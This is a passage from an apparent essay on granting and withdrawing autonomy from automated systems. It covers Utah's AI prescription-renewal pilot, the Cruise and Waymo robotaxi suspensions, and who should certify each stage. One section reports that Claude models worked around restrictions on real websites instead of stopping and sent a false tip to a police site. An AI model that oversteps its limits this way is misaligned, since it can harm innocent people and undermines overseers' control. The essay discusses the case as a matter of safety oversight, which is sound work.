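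The early phases are also small for a task in which some errors are severe. The agreement allows renewals of vitamin C and melatonin, but also of apixaban, a blood thinner that can cause serious bleeding, and flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that is dangerous for people with certain heart conditions. If each patient makes one request and the software approves 72% of them, the first two phases would produce about 900 renewals. Even if none of these contained a severe error, that would rule out only severe-error rates above 1 in 300. In phase 3, doctors reviewing a 5% sample would see only one in twenty severe errors. The state could catch more severe errors with the same number of reviews by having doctors check a larger share of renewals for riskier drugs.

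#### The first results

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the rest, the doctor asked for more information and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two accepted the renewal in 97% of cases. Doctors agreed with 69% of the software's refusals and considered the others too cautious.

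The 97% figure is biased in the software's favor because only the disputed cases got a second opinion, which could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A fairer check would also send some of the approved renewals to a second doctor. The doctors worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the software had gathered, so they might not have known about a symptom it didn't ask about. The state's office has started an independent review.

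The severity of the disagreements matters more than their number. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and said that Doctronic had rated the risk in disputed cases as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers had found possible vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

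Doctronic says it can adjust the software to approve more requests. The refusals that doctors considered too cautious amount to about 9% of all requests. If the software approved exactly those, about one in nine of its approvals would be of a kind it used to refuse. In practice it would probably also approve some requests that it had been right to refuse. The earlier approvals provide little evidence about either group, so the company should return to reviewing every renewal after such a change, which the phase plan doesn't require.

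Seven months after the launch, the trial was still in phase 1. Fierce Healthcare describes phase 2 as a check of 10% of cases, but the agreement requires doctors to review all of them. The difference matters because a hundred reviewed decisions without a severe error rule out only severe-error rates above 3%, while a thousand rule out rates above 0.3%.

#### The doctors' objections

In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the trial immediately. It complained that nobody had consulted it and warned that patients who renew without an assessment may stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians added that a renewal request can be a chance to notice a worsening condition. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) declined, pointing out that a doctor was still reviewing every refill.

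That is a good answer for phase 1, but it won't apply in phase 2, when the medicine reaches the patient before a doctor sees the decision. Doctronic's better argument is that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contact with the patient. If so, the software's questions could be an improvement. The state could find out by having independent doctors review a sample of ordinary renewals in the same way.

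The dispute led to changes. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered, in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), whether to require access to the patient's existing health record. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, lists stricter requirements for health records and the removal of one drug among the improvements to the trial. A staged trial makes small withdrawals and corrections like these possible.

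Utah has also extended the programme to other uses. It allowed another company, Legion Health, to renew prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs, with staged audits. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says these begin with 250 requests. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the state added three trials in October, one of which involves first prescriptions for acne. Choosing a treatment is a different task from continuing one, so good results with renewals are weak evidence that a system can handle first prescriptions, and each new use needs its own first stage. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the health law professor Michelle Mello warns that approving one use of AI in healthcare can quickly lead to a much larger role than anyone first intended.

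### Withdrawing all or part of a system's autonomy

In August 2023 California allowed Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco around the clock. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company to halve its fleet. Cruise could then expect half as many accidents, but each mile its cars drove remained as dangerous as before.

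On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The car's software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars but let it continue testing with a safety driver.

One severe crash is too little evidence to estimate a rate, and a human driver had caused the first collision. But the dragging exposed a fault that every car with the same software could repeat. The department also said that Cruise had shown it a video ending before the car dragged the woman, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise replied that it had shown the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that employees had tried to play the full video but had connection problems, and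 that they hadn't pointed out the dragging.

Cruise's incomplete account was a good reason to suspend all its driverless operation. The department relied on the company to report what its cars did, so it could no longer be sure that the rest of its record was complete. Correcting the software would not have solved that problem. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024, before driverless rides had resumed.

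In November 2026 California withdrew only part of Waymo's autonomy. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), from Fortune, reports that several of the company's cars had entered a closed construction area on a freeway, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and there were no collisions. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. A week later its cars were still carrying passengers on city streets.

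Here the authorities acted on a warning before any accident had happened. They also had a reason to treat freeways differently from the rest of the operating domain. Waymo's favourable crash statistics exclude freeways, so they provide little evidence of how its cars drive there. Errors on freeways are also more dangerous, because a car has nearly seven times as much kinetic energy at 65 miles an hour as at 25, and people may be working behind the barriers of a closed lane.

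The misread freeway closure is not a strong reason to restrict the cars in the city as well, because their record there already includes any injuries that such a weakness has caused. The same software drives in both places, and city streets are often closed too, so it would still be sensible to check how the cars have behaved at city roadworks. This was Waymo's second freeway pause of 2026, so the state should ask what has changed since the first before it lets the cars return.

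### When the setting is more dangerous than anyone assumed

An owner may have to withdraw autonomy from a system that is as reliable as before, because its task turns out to be more critical than it seemed. In October 2026 Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

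In July, a model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to Fortune, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". The tip was marked as spam, but a more convincing one could have sent detectives after an innocent person.

As with Replit's development agent, the criticality of these evaluations depended on what the model could reach. Anthropic could lower it for every evaluation at once by removing internet access, without first working out why each model had behaved as it did.

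The drawback of testing a model on copies of websites is that it may find the test easier to recognise. Anthropic could later restore part of the access, for example by letting models read public pages but not submit forms. The two-month delay suggests that Anthropic should first be able to detect an unwanted submission within hours.

### Who should decide

Somebody has to judge whether a system has met the conditions for the next stage. Sifakis and Harel note that independent agencies have certified most critical systems, and they accept self-certification only as a "temporary stopgap measure". In his 2026 article, Sifakis writes that certification gives people a basis for trust and accountability because it signals that somebody has evaluated the system against established standards.

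There are good arguments for letting developers decide. They know the system best, see its failures first and can act within hours. Waymo stopped its freeway rides nationwide although only California had ordered it to. An outside authority may also lack the staff to keep up. Utah's slides mention about 40 proposals for new healthcare trials, and each could produce several updates a year. If the machine is safer than the people it replaces, slow approval can lead to avoidable deaths.

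The main argument against self-certification is that the developer profits from moving to the next stage. Doctronic employs the doctors who judged its software, and it expected to move to fully automatic renewals soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The doctors may have judged honestly, but if they were too lenient, most of the harm falls on patients, who can't check their work.

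Independent approval has weaknesses too. An agency that depends on a company's reports can be misled, as the Cruise case showed. It may also lack the right knowledge. ABC News reports that a board of five AI specialists, none of them a doctor, oversaw the Utah trial, and that the head of the medical licensing board learned of it from the news. The state has since involved the licensing board. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that new proposals go to the licensing board's working group and that outside evaluators will also check them. An agency also needs agreed standards, and for many autonomous systems nobody has written them. Sifakis and Harel tolerate self-certification for now because they accept that such standards will take time.

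The two approaches suit different decisions. Anyone responsible for a system should be able to withdraw its autonomy at once, since an unnecessary withdrawal usually does little harm and is easy to reverse. Widening it should require independent approval when an error could seriously harm people who have no say, such as pedestrians, or who can't judge the risk, such as patients. The approving body should have direct access to the operating data so that it doesn't have to rely on the company's summary.

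The retailer can reasonably certify its own agent for $50 refunds, because it loses money when the agent pays too much. It has less reason to notice when the agent wrongly rejects a claim, since that saves it money. Someone outside the refund department should therefore review a sample of rejected claims before the agent moves to the next stage.
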